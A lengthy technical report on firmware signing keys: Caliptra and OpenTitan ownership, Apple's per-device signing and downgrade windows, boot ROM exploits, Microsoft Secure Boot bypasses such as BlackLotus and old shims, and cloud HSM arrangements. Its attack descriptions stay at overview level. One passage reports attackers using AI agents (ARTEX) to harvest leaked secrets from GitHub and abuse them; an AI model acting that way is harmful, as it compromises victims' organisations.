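Caliptra lets the buyer veto firmware by requiring the owner's signatures. A thief with only the chipmaker's keys cannot install new firmware on a chip that is locked to its owner's key. Locking is optional and means putting a hash of the owner's public key in the chip's fuses. An unlocked chip accepts whichever owner key comes with the firmware, so a thief with the chipmaker's keys could supply an owner key too. The chip reports which owner key it accepted, but only someone who read that report would notice the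 substitution. The veto also does not protect against an owner who wants to run forged firmware.

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* explains that when a chip changes owners, the previous owner or the company that set up the chip must endorse the new owner's keys. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes how a large buyer can manage the keys that the factory writes into the buyer's chips, a role usually held by the chipmaker. OpenTitan also lets a signer restrict a signature to particular devices, so that the signed firmware will not start on others.

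### Signing to a deadline

ICANN and certificate authorities can keep their root keys in a safe because they rarely use the keys and can schedule each use in advance. Firmware keys are needed more often. Intel's *BpmGen2 User Guide* tells equipment makers to produce a new Boot Guard policy file for every update of their boot firmware, and each file needs a signature. The documents give no signing counts, but a company with 30 products and monthly updates would need 360 production signatures a year.

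Deadlines put more pressure on signing than the number of signatures does. A product launch has a fixed date, and a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using cannot wait for a quarterly signing ceremony. IBM therefore keeps its HSM connected to a server that handles requests as they arrive. This is convenient for engineers, but it also lets an intruder with a signer's credentials request signatures at any hour.

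Keeping one key offline to approve an everyday key, as certificate authorities do, reduces the risk. *SBL Build and Sign*, from the open-source firmware project Slim Bootloader, lists one Boot Guard key that approves other keys and another that signs the policy file. Caliptra's ROM has no such intermediate step, so one of the elliptic-curve keys on the chip's list must sign every release, though the chipmaker can keep the others offline as spares. CHIPS Alliance recommends several HSMs, kept far apart, for some of Caliptra's quantum-resistant keys.

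The factory key that signs identity certificates is probably used the most, since every chip needs at least one certificate. A factory that makes a million chips a year would need about 2,700 signatures a day, too many to hold a ceremony for each. A thief could use this key to certify counterfeit chips as genuine, but not to sign firmware.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some of what companies publish by testing the product. Cloudflare confirmed that its servers reject unsigned firmware, and IOActive reads AMD's fuse settings to see which protections an equipment maker has turned on. Researchers can also fill gaps in the documentation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines a security feature that NVIDIA's official documents describe only sparsely. The researchers inspected and modified NVIDIA's software to understand the feature.

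Outsiders can't tell from a signature how a company keeps its key, because a signature from a guarded HSM looks exactly like one from a key on an engineer's laptop. They need the company or an auditor to tell them. The documents on NVIDIA's GPU and BlueField firmware do not disclose where the company keeps its production keys, how many people can use them, whether signing needs a quorum, or whether anyone outside the company audits the process. The documents on AMD's secure processor omit the same details, except that Cloudflare, an AMD customer, says AMD's key is in an HSM. Cloudflare gives no details about the device or who operates it. AMD's own release notes for the secure processor, *PSP FW Delivery Release Note*, mark files as signed with a production key but don't explain how AMD protects it. The Intel documents are no more informative about Intel's own keys.

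Customers may know more than the public. The open-source firmware project coreboot notes that AMD provides the secure processor's specification only under a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements could also cover key custody, but outsiders cannot tell.

Even IBM's account describes only a design from January 2020. It does not show how people have used the design since, including whether auditors read the logs or whether three different people hold the parts of the master key, an arrangement Engel calls ideal but does not require. The list of weaknesses is the most credible part, because IBM had little to gain by exaggerating them. Other chipmakers probably have to trust people in similar positions, since they also need people to build the firmware and run the signing server.

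## Apple's per-device firmware signing

The chipmakers described above usually sign a firmware release once, and every chip that trusts the key can use that signature. Apple also requires a new signature each time someone installs an operating system on an iPhone or iPad. An Apple server makes this signature on request, for one device and one version. Apple can therefore stop further installations of an old release by declining to sign them, without sending anything to the devices.

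### One update and one refused downgrade

Suppose that an iPhone runs iOS 26.6.2 and its owner installs iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, the day it comes out. Apple's *Secure software updates* and The iPhone Wiki's *APTicket* describe the main steps:

1. The phone, or a computer connected to it, downloads the new software.
2. The phone's boot code generates a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. Apple's authorisation server receives the nonce, a hash of each part of the software, and the phone's Exclusive Chip Identification (ECID), a number unique to its chip.
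4. The server compares the hashes with those of the versions that Apple currently permits. It finds iOS 27 among them, so it signs a ticket containing the hashes, the ECID and the nonce.
5. The phone checks that the signature is Apple's, that the ECID and nonce are its own, and that the hashes match the software. Everything matches, so the installation goes ahead.

The boot code checks the signature, the ECID and the hashes again whenever the phone starts. Apple does not mention the nonce in its account of this later check, presumably because the same ticket has to work at every start.

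Now suppose the owner tries to go back from iOS 27 to iOS 26.6.2 on 22 September. Apple had stopped signing that version the day before, according to MacRumors' *You Can No Longer Downgrade From iOS 27 to iOS 26* (2026). The server receives a new nonce, the same ECID and the hashes of iOS 26.6.2. It finds no permitted version with those hashes and refuses to sign. The old files are genuine, unaltered Apple software, but the phone will not install them without a new ticket.

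Apple also had a newer release of the old system, iOS 26.7, but Levytam (2026) points out in *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.6.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 27* that it had no restore image, the complete file an owner would need to downgrade. Apple can thus block a downgrade by withholding either the signature or the file.

### Signing windows

A version's signing window is the period in which Apple's server will authorise it. Apple typically closes the window a week or so after a newer version is released, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 26.2.1* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 18.6.2, blocking iOS 26 downgrades* and MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 No Longer Signed by Apple, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 26.4.1* (2026) give the same interval.

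| Old version | When Apple stopped signing it | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.6.2 | September 2025 | iOS 26, released a week earlier |
| iOS 26.2 | 2 February 2026 | iOS 26.2.1, released the previous week |
| iOS 26.4 | 15 April 2026 | iOS 26.4.1, released a week earlier |
| iOS 26.6.2 | 21 September 2026 | iOS 27, released a week earlier |

Apple keeps the window short mainly for security. When it releases a new version, it publishes a list of the flaws it has fixed, so attackers can learn what is wrong with the old one.

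Most vendors prevent downgrades by having the device reject any version older than a stored minimum or the version it already runs. The developer saurik explains in *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* that this was not enough for Apple, because an owner can still reinstall the same old version indefinitely, or update a long-unused phone to any later version, including one with known flaws. Apple's server instead permits only the versions Apple chooses at that moment.

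After Apple stops signing an old version, a phone that already runs it keeps working because its ticket remains valid. An owner who never updates or reinstalls can therefore keep using flawed software.

Apple has also stopped signing new releases and then resumed signing some of them. On 26 January 2026 it released updates to iOS 12, 15, 16 and 18 for older devices. Two days later it stopped signing all four, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing Newly Released iOS Updates for Older iPhones [Updated]* (2026). Apple gave no reason, but the Australian phone company Telstra was investigating why some older Apple devices could not connect to its network, even for emergency calls. Apple resumed signing three of the updates the same day but left iOS 16.7.13 unsigned. It released a newer version of iOS 16 on 2 February.

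Some signing windows last for years. Apple kept signing iOS 8.4.1 because certain devices had to install it before iOS 9. In July 2026, Apple stopped authorising the modem firmware for this and other old versions, as MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Ability to Restore iPhone 5c, iPad Mini, and More [Updated]* (2026) describes. Apple was still signing iOS itself, but owners of the affected iPhones and iPads, all more than ten years old, could not reinstall it without the modem firmware. Apple resumed signing the firmware on 9 July, the day the reports appeared. MacRumors called this a fix, which suggests the interruption was a mistake.

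### Saved authorisations and replay

Apple's first version of the system, introduced with the iPhone 3GS in 2009, did not use a nonce. For each file, the server returned a block of data containing the phone's ECID and a signature. Users called these blocks SHSH blobs, probably from "signature hash". An ECID never changes, so a user could carry out a replay attack by saving a blob and reusing it after Apple had stopped signing that firmware version.

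In *Caching Apple's Signature Server*, saurik describes a server that exploited this weakness. It collected blobs while Apple was still signing a version and supplied them after Apple stopped. The server had stored version 3.0 blobs for more than 50,000 iPhone 3GS phones before Apple stopped signing that version, and its database later grew to tens of millions of ECIDs. It could request blobs using only a phone's ECID, so Apple was evidently not checking that each request came from the phone itself. But Apple could easily block bulk requests from a few servers, so saurik moved the collection to an app on users' phones.

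Apple added the nonce in iOS 5, released in 2011. It also replaced the separate blobs with a single ticket, the APTicket, that covers all the files the phone uses to start. If someone replays an old ticket during an installation, its nonce doesn't match the one the phone has just generated. With a 64-bit nonce, the chance of an accidental match would be about 1 in 18 billion billion.

Replay still worked in some cases. Apple could not replace the first boot stage on devices it had already sold, and that stage still accepted blobs without a nonce. Owners with the right saved blobs could therefore return to iOS 4, which did not use tickets. As saurik understood it, another trick relied on the device failing to change its nonce, so a saved ticket could be reused like an old blob. Apple fixed most of these mistakes in later versions of iOS.

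The tickets that saurik's app collected for iOS 6 were useless because its requests left out the hashes of some files. Apple's server signed the tickets anyway, but a phone could not start with a ticket that covered only part of its software. Nobody noticed for months, partly because few people had a reason to use the tickets.

### When the boot ROM is flawed

Apple's server can refuse to sign a version, but the phone has to enforce the refusal. Enforcement starts in the boot ROM, so an attacker who takes control there can skip the signature check. An early flaw called limera1n let owners of some older devices install any version for which they had saved authorisations.

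The best-known case is checkm8, which a researcher called axi0mX published in September 2019. It works on devices with Apple's A5 to A11 chips, including every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the vulnerability centre CERT/CC, explain that checkm8 lets someone holding the device run their own code as the device starts. The effect ends when the device restarts, so the attacker must then repeat the attack. The attack does not give access to data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, unless the attacker has the owner's PIN or fingerprint. Hatleback and colleagues said that only replacing the device would guarantee protection.

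On the day checkm8 was disclosed, Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) advised journalists, activists and politicians to switch to a phone with an A12 chip or newer, which checkm8 did not affect. But in 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a similar attack on the boot ROM of the A12 and A13. According to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*, it lets an attacker with physical access load unsigned firmware. Apple responded that the attack does not expose user data directly and that iPhones with an A14 chip or newer are not affected.

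Together, checkm8 and usbliter8 work on every iPhone chip generation from the A5 to the A13. Both require physical access, which protects owners from remote attackers but does not stop an owner from running software that Apple has refused to authorise. On these phones, Apple can therefore enforce its signing policy only on owners who are unable or unwilling to use the attacks.

### Narrower signatures, but an online key

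Per-device signing limits the damage from a single mistaken signature. A ticket for a flawed release works on only one device and, if the nonce works as intended, for only one installation. But this does not help if someone steals Apple's signing key or takes over the signing server, because they can then make a new ticket for any device.

Live control also avoids the main weakness of storing minimum versions in fuses, because Apple can change its list of permitted versions once and the change applies to every later installation. In January 2026, this let Apple stop the spread of an apparently faulty update within two days. Phones that had already installed the update still needed a fixed version.

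Per-device signing requires Apple to run a signing service that can handle a major release. If 100 million devices updated in one week, the server would have to make about 165 signatures a second on average. Before Apple introduced tickets, each file needed its own signature, and by saurik's estimate the server had to make 10 to 20 times as many. Requests come too fast for a quorum to approve each one, so the online service needs access to a working key day and night. A quorum could still approve changes to the list of permitted versions, which Apple changes much less often.

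Apple states that updating any device with an Apple-designed chip always requires a connection to its servers, so owners depend on this service for as long as they keep their devices. During the July 2026 interruption, working phones were unaffected, but owners whose software broke could not reinstall it. An outage would be more disruptive for AI chips that needed regular licences to keep running.

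Even owners who want no new features may need Apple's authorisation to install an update. The January 2026 updates for iOS 12 and iOS 15 replaced a certificate that expires in January 2027. iMessage, FaceTime and Apple Account sign-in will stop working on devices without the new certificate.

### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can see changes in Apple's signing policy almost immediately, because a version can no longer be installed once Apple stops signing it. Mendes (2026), in *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads*, credits Aaron Perris with spotting both the July interruption and its end. Researchers can also record the network traffic. *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (2022) describes an Apple TV update observed this way. The device fetched a signed description of the available software, checked the download and then contacted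 the authorisation server. These steps fit Apple's documentation, which the paper relies on for the details of the last exchange.

Such observations do not show how Apple guards the signing key. Apple does not say in its account of software updates whether the key is in an HSM, how many people can change the list of permitted versions, or whether anyone outside the company audits the service. Apple also mentions no public record of the tickets it has signed. Because each ticket is for one device, Apple or an intruder in its server could authorise special software for a single phone without the owners of other phones seeing anything unusual.

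## Microsoft's signing of other companies' boot code

Microsoft signs boot code that other companies write, whereas Apple signs only its own software, for devices it also designs. Almost every PC accepts Microsoft's signature. PCs check it using UEFI Secure Boot, which arrived with Windows 8. UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) is the standard for the firmware that starts a PC. Before this firmware hands over to an operating system, Secure Boot checks the signatures on the boot loader, which loads the operating system, and on anything else that runs this early, such as diagnostic tools and the firmware on a graphics card.

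Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the private keys used to make these signatures. Attackers have still bypassed Secure Boot several times, because Microsoft had signed unsafe code.

### Four stores of keys and hashes

A PC's firmware keeps the Secure Boot policy in four stores, which Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes:

| Store | What it contains | Who controls it |
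|---|---|---|
| Platform key | The public key at the top of the hierarchy | Usually the PC's manufacturer |
| Key exchange keys | Public keys of those who may change the two lists below | The platform key's owner decides whose keys to include, usually Microsoft's and sometimes its own |
| Allowed list (DB) | Certificates and hashes of code that may run | Anyone with a key exchange key |
| Denied list (DBX) | Certificates and hashes of code that must not run | Anyone with a key exchange key, but in practice mostly Microsoft |

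The firmware runs a boot loader if the allowed list covers it and the denied list does not. For most of Secure Boot's history, the allowed list has held two Microsoft certificates from 2011. One covers the Windows boot loader, and the other, the Microsoft UEFI CA 2011, covers code from other companies.

Most PCs trust this third-party certificate because a manufacturer cannot know which operating system or graphics card a buyer will install. Without a common signer, every Linux distribution would have to get its own key into every manufacturer's firmware. However, Microsoft's "Secured-core" Windows 11 PCs should have third-party trust switched off by default, according to *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) by the Slovak security firm ESET.

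### From submission to signature

Linux distributions use a small boot loader called a shim to avoid asking Microsoft for a signature on every update. A PC running Ubuntu, a distribution from the company Canonical, starts like this:

1. The PC's firmware checks the shim against Microsoft's certificate.
2. The shim contains Canonical's certificate, which it uses to check a larger boot loader called GRUB 2.
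3. GRUB 2 checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, against Canonical's certificate and starts it.

Canonical can itself sign new versions of GRUB 2 and the kernel, and needs Microsoft only when the shim changes. But a PC that accepts a shim because Microsoft signed it will also accept whatever the distribution signs later. The number of other programs trusted by each old shim that ESET examined ranged from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred. A PC's owner can also add their own keys, and the shim will accept programs signed with those too.

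To get a signature, a company builds its boot code and submits the finished file to Microsoft. Since 2017, shim applicants have also published their submissions in an open repository called shim-review, where the project's maintainers vet them before Microsoft signs. The application form asks how the applicant protects its own signing key. Every shim approved this way has a public record, but shims from before 2017 do not, and other third-party boot code still has no equivalent review.

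A review before signing cannot catch a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, so the shim project also needed a good way to withdraw old versions. It uses Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), in which each program carries its name and a generation number. Developers raise the number whenever they fix a security flaw. The signature covers both the name and the number, so an attacker cannot change them. The PC stores a minimum generation for each program name. Suppose GRUB 2 is at generation 4 when someone finds a flaw. The fixed release becomes generation 5, and an update raises the minimum to 5. The shim then refuses to load any older GRUB 2, whichever company built it.

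The shim also checks its own generation number before anything else. But the shim, not the firmware, enforces SBAT, and shims older than version 15.3 do not support it. An attacker can therefore avoid the check by replacing a current shim with an old one that Microsoft has signed. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* mentions that Microsoft has a newer version-number scheme of its own.

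### Genuine signatures on unsafe code

The first large failure was BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2 that two researchers at the security firm Eclypsium disclosed in 2020. GRUB 2 could write past the end of a block of memory, which let an attacker run their own code before the operating system started. Virtually every Linux distribution used GRUB 2. Windows PCs were exposed too, because an attacker could copy a vulnerable GRUB 2 and its shim onto any PC that trusted Microsoft's third-party certificate.

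Linux distributions had to release fixed versions, and Microsoft had to put the old ones on the denied list. But ESET found that old shims, which PCs still trusted in early 2026, accepted GRUB 2 files that were probably vulnerable to BootHole. Some old copies of GRUB 2 therefore seem to have remained usable for almost six years.

BlackLotus showed that Microsoft had the same problem with its own code. BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that starts before the operating system and can therefore switch off the system's defences. ESET reported that a seller had offered it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. It used a flaw in the Windows boot loader, nicknamed Baton Drop, that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Microsoft's update gave PCs a fixed boot loader but did not make them reject the flawed versions, so BlackLotus could include a flawed version and use that.

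The seller advertised that Microsoft could not revoke the vulnerable files because hundreds of boot loaders still in use had the flaw. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) confirmed that the files were still not on the denied list in March 2023. In May, Microsoft patched a related flaw and offered a revocation that administrators had to start manually. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* warned in June that PCs still trusted the flawed boot loaders and that administrators should not consider the threat fully dealt with.

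More than three years later, the revocation was still manual. In October 2026, Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) described a successor to BlackLotus that used the same flaw. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan in early 2026. Kaspersky suspects APT41, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. The victims had installed Microsoft's patch but had not carried out the revocation. Kaspersky's researchers think the attackers expected this and so found it worthwhile to copy a bootkit that exploited a four-year-old flaw.

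Two other cases involved less common software. One was CVE-2024-7344, a flaw in a third-party application that loaded other programs with its own code instead of UEFI's standard functions. According to Security Affairs, the application would therefore run an unsigned program from a specially made file even when Secure Boot was on. ESET (2025) found that most UEFI-based systems were exposed, because an attacker could add a copy of the application to a machine that didn't have it. ESET reported the flaw in June 2024, and Microsoft revoked the vulnerable files about seven months later, on 14 January 2025.

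In February 2026, ESET reported 11 old shims, all version 0.9 or earlier, that Microsoft had signed and not revoked. They came from several Linux distributions, a disk-wiping tool, PC diagnostic software and a system that Finland's examination board had used for school-leaving exams. The oldest dates from 2013 or earlier. Microsoft revoked the shims on 9 June 2026, and ESET published the details in July. *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that Secure Boot had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years.

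The shims were unsafe in several ways. One from Oracle trusted a build of GRUB 2 that included commands designed to load unsigned code, and Oracle should have left those commands out. Some shims were too old to read a list of owner keys that administrators had withdrawn. Others had a flaw in which two checks read a signature's length from different places in the file. An attacker could make the two lengths differ, so that the shim compared its list of revoked certificates with meaningless data. The shim project had fixed this flaw about ten years earlier. ESET points out that attackers needed only a copy of an old shim and a basic understanding of how shims work, and did not have to find a new flaw.

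Signed code can be dangerous even without a bug. In 2025, Eclypsium found that more than 200,000 computers made by Framework had shipped with signed diagnostic tools that could write to any part of memory. An attacker could use them to turn off signature checks while Windows continued to report that Secure Boot was on. The tools did what their developers intended, so a signer who checked them for bugs might still have signed them.

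These attacks require existing access to the PC. Microsoft stresses that attackers need administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus. They use it to stay hidden and keep their access after a restart, and sometimes even after the operating system is reinstalled. "Trivial to bypass" therefore describes the difficulty fairly, but it overstates the danger to an ordinary PC that nobody has broken into.

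### Why revocation was slow

PCs typically reserve only about 32 kilobytes for the denied list. Blocking one file takes 48 bytes, 32 for the file's hash and 16 for a label showing who added it, so the list can hold fewer than 700 hashes. According to ESET, the response to BootHole alone used about a third of the space. If Microsoft had blocked 500 Windows boot loaders one by one after BlackLotus, they would have taken up about three-quarters of it.

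Denying a certificate takes much less space because one entry blocks everything signed under it, but that includes safe files. Administrators complete the BlackLotus fix this way, by adding the 2011 certificate for Windows' boot loader to the denied list. They must first install a boot loader signed under a newer certificate. They must also replace old recovery discs and the files used to start PCs over an organisation's network, because the old ones will stop working.

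Applying these updates in the wrong order can leave a PC unable to start. CERT/CC advises administrators to update the boot loaders and the allowed list before the denied list, and to test on a few machines. Even after a successful update, Windows may prompt for a recovery key on PCs with encrypted disks because the Secure Boot settings have changed, and some owners cannot find that key.

These risks explain why Microsoft left the BlackLotus revocation to administrators. An automatic update that stopped one PC in a thousand from starting would disable a million machines for every billion that received it, and most of their owners would never have faced a bootkit. But the BlackX victims were foreign ministries or similar organisations, which had good reason to expect one. A voluntary step protects only those who know about it.

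The 11 shims stayed trusted for up to 13 years because nobody had a complete list of what Microsoft had signed. Most of the delay came before ESET reported the problem. Microsoft then resolved it in less than four months, since few PCs still depended on those files. ESET says that nobody can reliably tell how many other shims from before 2017 remain trusted.

### Replacing the 2011 certificates

All of Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates expired in 2026. Microsoft had created replacements in 2023:

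| 2011 certificate | Purpose | Expired | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Approves changes to the allowed and denied lists | 24 June 2026 | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | Covers third-party boot loaders, applications and firmware on add-in cards | 27 June 2026 | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for boot loaders and applications; Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for add-in cards |
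| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | Covers the Windows boot loader | 19 October 2026 | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

The 2011 certificate covered both boot loaders and device firmware from other companies. The new certificates separate the two, so the owner of a Windows server can now trust the firmware on its network card without also trusting every Linux boot loader that Microsoft has signed.

Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date, so PCs kept starting after the expiry. A PC with a 2011 certificate on its allowed list still accepts everything signed under it, unless the denied list blocks it. The expiry therefore did not block forgotten shims or the boot loaders that BlackX uses. Microsoft kept signing new third-party code under the old certificate until it expired, so that PCs without the new certificate could run that code.

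Hicks (2025) added in a November 2026 update to *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* that PCs without the new certificates still start and receive ordinary Windows updates. However, they can no longer receive new entries for the allowed and denied lists or fixes to the Windows boot loader, so they will continue to accept any dangerous file that Microsoft revokes in the future. iTnews' *Windows Secure Boot certificates expire in June, Microsoft warns* reports that these PCs may also be unable to start newer operating systems or use newer hardware whose code has only a 2023 signature.

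Microsoft needed each manufacturer's cooperation to make the change, because under the UEFI standard the owner of a PC's platform key must approve any new key exchange key. Support for older machines varied. Eclypsium notes that Dell issued firmware updates for three recent generations of its PowerEdge servers by the end of 2025 but will issue none for the two generations before them. If someone resets the firmware of one of these older servers to its factory settings, the server will lose any certificates that Windows has installed and may not start.

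Microsoft first included the new certificates in its monthly Windows update in January 2026, for PCs it was confident could handle the change, and added more PCs in February (Microsoft, 2026). On each selected PC, a task that runs every 12 hours installs the certificates, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates*. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* describes a further expansion in June, when the first of the old certificates expired.

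In July, Microsoft suspended the Secure Boot certificate update on some Windows 11 PCs. Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) attributes this to incompatible firmware that could disrupt the installation. Collins (2026) writes in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that some older devices may never get the new certificates because their manufacturers no longer supply updates.

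Microsoft planned to keep delivering the new certificates in the months after the June deadline. Eclypsium, which sells a tool for finding affected PCs, warned of a permanent gap for any machine that missed the deadline, which therefore seems too strong. It is unclear how many PCs still lack the certificates, because Microsoft's rollout record, which runs to July 2026, doesn't give the number or share of PCs updated. Many PCs built since 2024 came with the new certificates, so those without them are probably mostly older machines.

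### One signer for every PC

Better protection of Microsoft's private keys would not have prevented any of these failures. The companies were entitled to submit their code, and Microsoft meant to sign it. An HSM would have signed the same files, and a quorum would probably have approved them, because most of the flaws were unknown at the time. The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that the keys are well guarded. Microsoft does not describe how it stores them in its account of the certificate change, and hackers have stolen a different Microsoft key, one for consumer accounts.

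The greater weakness was that each signature was valid on so many machines. A shim that Microsoft signed for Finnish exams worked on Windows PCs anywhere in the world until someone noticed. Apple's tickets are each valid for only one device. Microsoft would find it hard to copy this approach, because a PC has to start without contacting a server, and Microsoft does not control the PC's hardware or choose its operating system. But it could narrow its signatures in other ways, as the separate certificate for add-in cards does.

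Having many signers would not necessarily be safer. A Linux distribution would need a signature from every PC manufacturer, and each manufacturer would have to run its own reviews and revocations. Some manufacturers have handled their existing keys badly, and even sold PCs with a test platform key whose secret half later leaked. A single signer makes revocation easier to organise, because one update to the denied list could revoke all 11 shims on every PC that installed it. But each mistake by a single signer affects far more machines.

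A complete public list of signed files would help whichever arrangement a vendor chose. ESET wants Microsoft to extend the openness of shim-review to all third-party boot code, so that outsiders can look for old files that need revoking. Such a list would have been easy to keep from the start, but rebuilding one now requires searching old installation discs and software packages.

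## Signing keys kept in cloud services

A company that signs code can rent an HSM from a cloud provider instead of running its own. This makes the signing key harder to steal, but anyone who obtains the right account credentials may be able to request signatures from anywhere. The three largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, offer four arrangements between them:

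| Arrangement | Examples | Where the key exists unencrypted | What checks a signing request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key management service | AWS KMS, Google Cloud HSM | In an HSM that serves many customers | The provider's software |
| Single-customer HSM | AWS CloudHSM, Azure Managed HSM | In an HSM, or part of one, reserved for the customer | The HSM or access rules specific to it |
| External key | Google Cloud External Key Manager | In a system outside the cloud | The provider's software, then the external system |
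| Hosted signing service | Microsoft Artifact Signing | In the provider's HSM | The provider, which also verifies the customer's identity and issues the certificate |

### One request to a shared service

Suppose that a chipmaker's build server needs a signature on a firmware hash, and the key is in Google Cloud HSM. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* and Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture* describe what happens:

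1. The build server sends the hash, the name of the key and a credential for its account.
2. Google's software checks the credential, then consults the customer's access policy to see whether this account may sign with this key.
3. The software fetches the key from a database. The key has two layers of encryption, and the software removes only the outer one.
4. An HSM receives the key and the hash, removes the inner layer, signs the hash and returns the signature.

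Because the database holds the encrypted key, any of Google's HSMs in the same region can use the key, and the key survives if an HSM breaks. AWS KMS works similarly. AWS says a key is unencrypted only in the HSM's memory, for the few milliseconds each operation takes. Google also offers keys that ordinary servers decrypt and use without an HSM. Programs request signatures from both types the same way, so a customer has to check which type it has.

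Both companies say that their staff cannot see unencrypted keys. At Google, several members of the HSM team must approve any change to an HSM's configuration. But staff might be able to misuse a key without seeing it. Google's HSMs accept requests only from Google's own service, and rely on that service to check the customer's permissions. Someone who could alter the service's software could, in principle, make an HSM sign something without the customer's approval. Google's main protection against this is a rule that its servers run only reviewed and tested code, but outsiders cannot easily verify that this rule is followed.

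The logs contain less than an investigator would want. Google always records administrative changes to HSM keys, but customers must switch on the logs that cover everyday use. AWS records each signing operation in its CloudTrail log. The example entry in AWS's *Sign* contains the user's name, the time, the network address, the key and the algorithm, but not the hash of the signed data or the signature itself. One customer wanted to publish a log proving that a key had never signed unknown code, and asked about this gap in *Can Cloudtrail support KMS code signing transparency logs (e.g. by logging signatures)?*. A company can still compare the number of signing operations in the log with the number of releases it made, so 13 operations for 12 releases would reveal one that needs explaining.

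### Stolen credentials instead of stolen keys

As with any HSM, an intruder on the chipmaker's build server cannot copy the key but can use the server's credential to request signatures. With a cloud service, the intruder can also copy the credential and use it from another computer, unless the chipmaker restricts where requests can come from. The chipmaker can cancel a stolen credential within minutes, which is much easier than making every device reject a stolen key.

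Credentials are also easier to find than keys in an HSM, since developers sometimes leave them in published source code. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that carry out attacks. The agents searched the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets and used them to act inside the victims' organisations. A month earlier, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked the same framework to the abuse of application credentials across many Microsoft 365 customers. These campaigns targeted business applications, but a credential for requesting signatures could leak in the same way.

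### An HSM for one customer

A chipmaker that uses AWS CloudHSM creates user accounts on the HSM itself. Its build server logs in over a connection that AWS cannot read. The HSM checks the login and whether the user may use the key, then creates the signature internally and returns it. AWS delivers the HSM's own log to the chipmaker's AWS account, separately from CloudTrail.

AWS keeps a limited login on each hardware security module (HSM). According to AWS, its staff can use this login to monitor the HSM, make encrypted backups and extract logs, but not to use or read keys. AWS also cannot recover the keys if the customer loses its credentials.

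CloudHSM lets a customer creating a key require a quorum of users to approve every signature, according to AWS. If the chipmaker sets the quorum at three, an intruder with one person's stolen credentials cannot sign anything. However, three people must then be available for each release, including urgent fixes.

The quorums at Google and Microsoft protect other operations. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* gives the example of five administrators, three of whom must approve changes to the customer's group of HSMs. Creating a key or signing with it requires no quorum. The administrators can disable the group, which cuts off Google's access but also makes the keys unusable. They must renew the group at least every 120 days, or Google's system disables it. Keeping a firmware key in use for ten years would take about 30 renewals, each approved by a quorum.

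In Azure Managed HSM, the quorum protects a file called the security domain, which the customer needs to recover its keys after a disaster. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* adds that the customer sets separate rules for who may perform each operation. Microsoft handles requests in protected areas of the processor, which it says even staff with physical access cannot read.

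Most of these services use HSMs with current level 3 certificates under FIPS 140-3. The certificate for CloudHSM's older hardware was due to move to the historical list in January 2026, and AWS recommends that customers switch to the newer type. Google's documentation, last updated in April 2026, still lists a certificate under the older FIPS 140-2.

### A key outside the cloud

Some customers want to use cloud services without putting their keys in the provider's data centres. With Google's External Key Manager, the build server sends its request to Google, which checks the account and the access policy and forwards the request to a key system run by the customer or a partner. That system can apply its own policy, sign, and return the signature. Google Cloud can attach a reason code to each request, and the external system can refuse requests whose reasons the customer has not approved.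 Both sides can keep logs. Google's staff never have the key, and the customer can withdraw Google's permission to use it at any time.

Google supports signing with external keys, but only for some signature algorithms, and AWS and Microsoft do not support it. According to AWS's *KMS keys in external key stores*, AWS allows only symmetric encryption keys in these stores, which use the same secret to encrypt and decrypt data. Microsoft's version, still in preview, is for protecting stored data.

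External keys also make signing less reliable, because a fault in the customer's system or the connection stops every request. AWS warns that for most customers this risk will outweigh the perceived security benefit. A chipmaker that already runs its own HSM would gain little from external keys, since its build server could send the hash straight to that HSM.

### How an HSM can vouch for a key

Key attestation gives customers remote evidence that their key is really in an HSM, since they cannot inspect Google's data centre themselves. When the HSM creates a key, it also produces a statement of the key's properties and signs that statement with a separate key of its own. Certificates link this separate key to both the HSM's manufacturer and the cloud provider.

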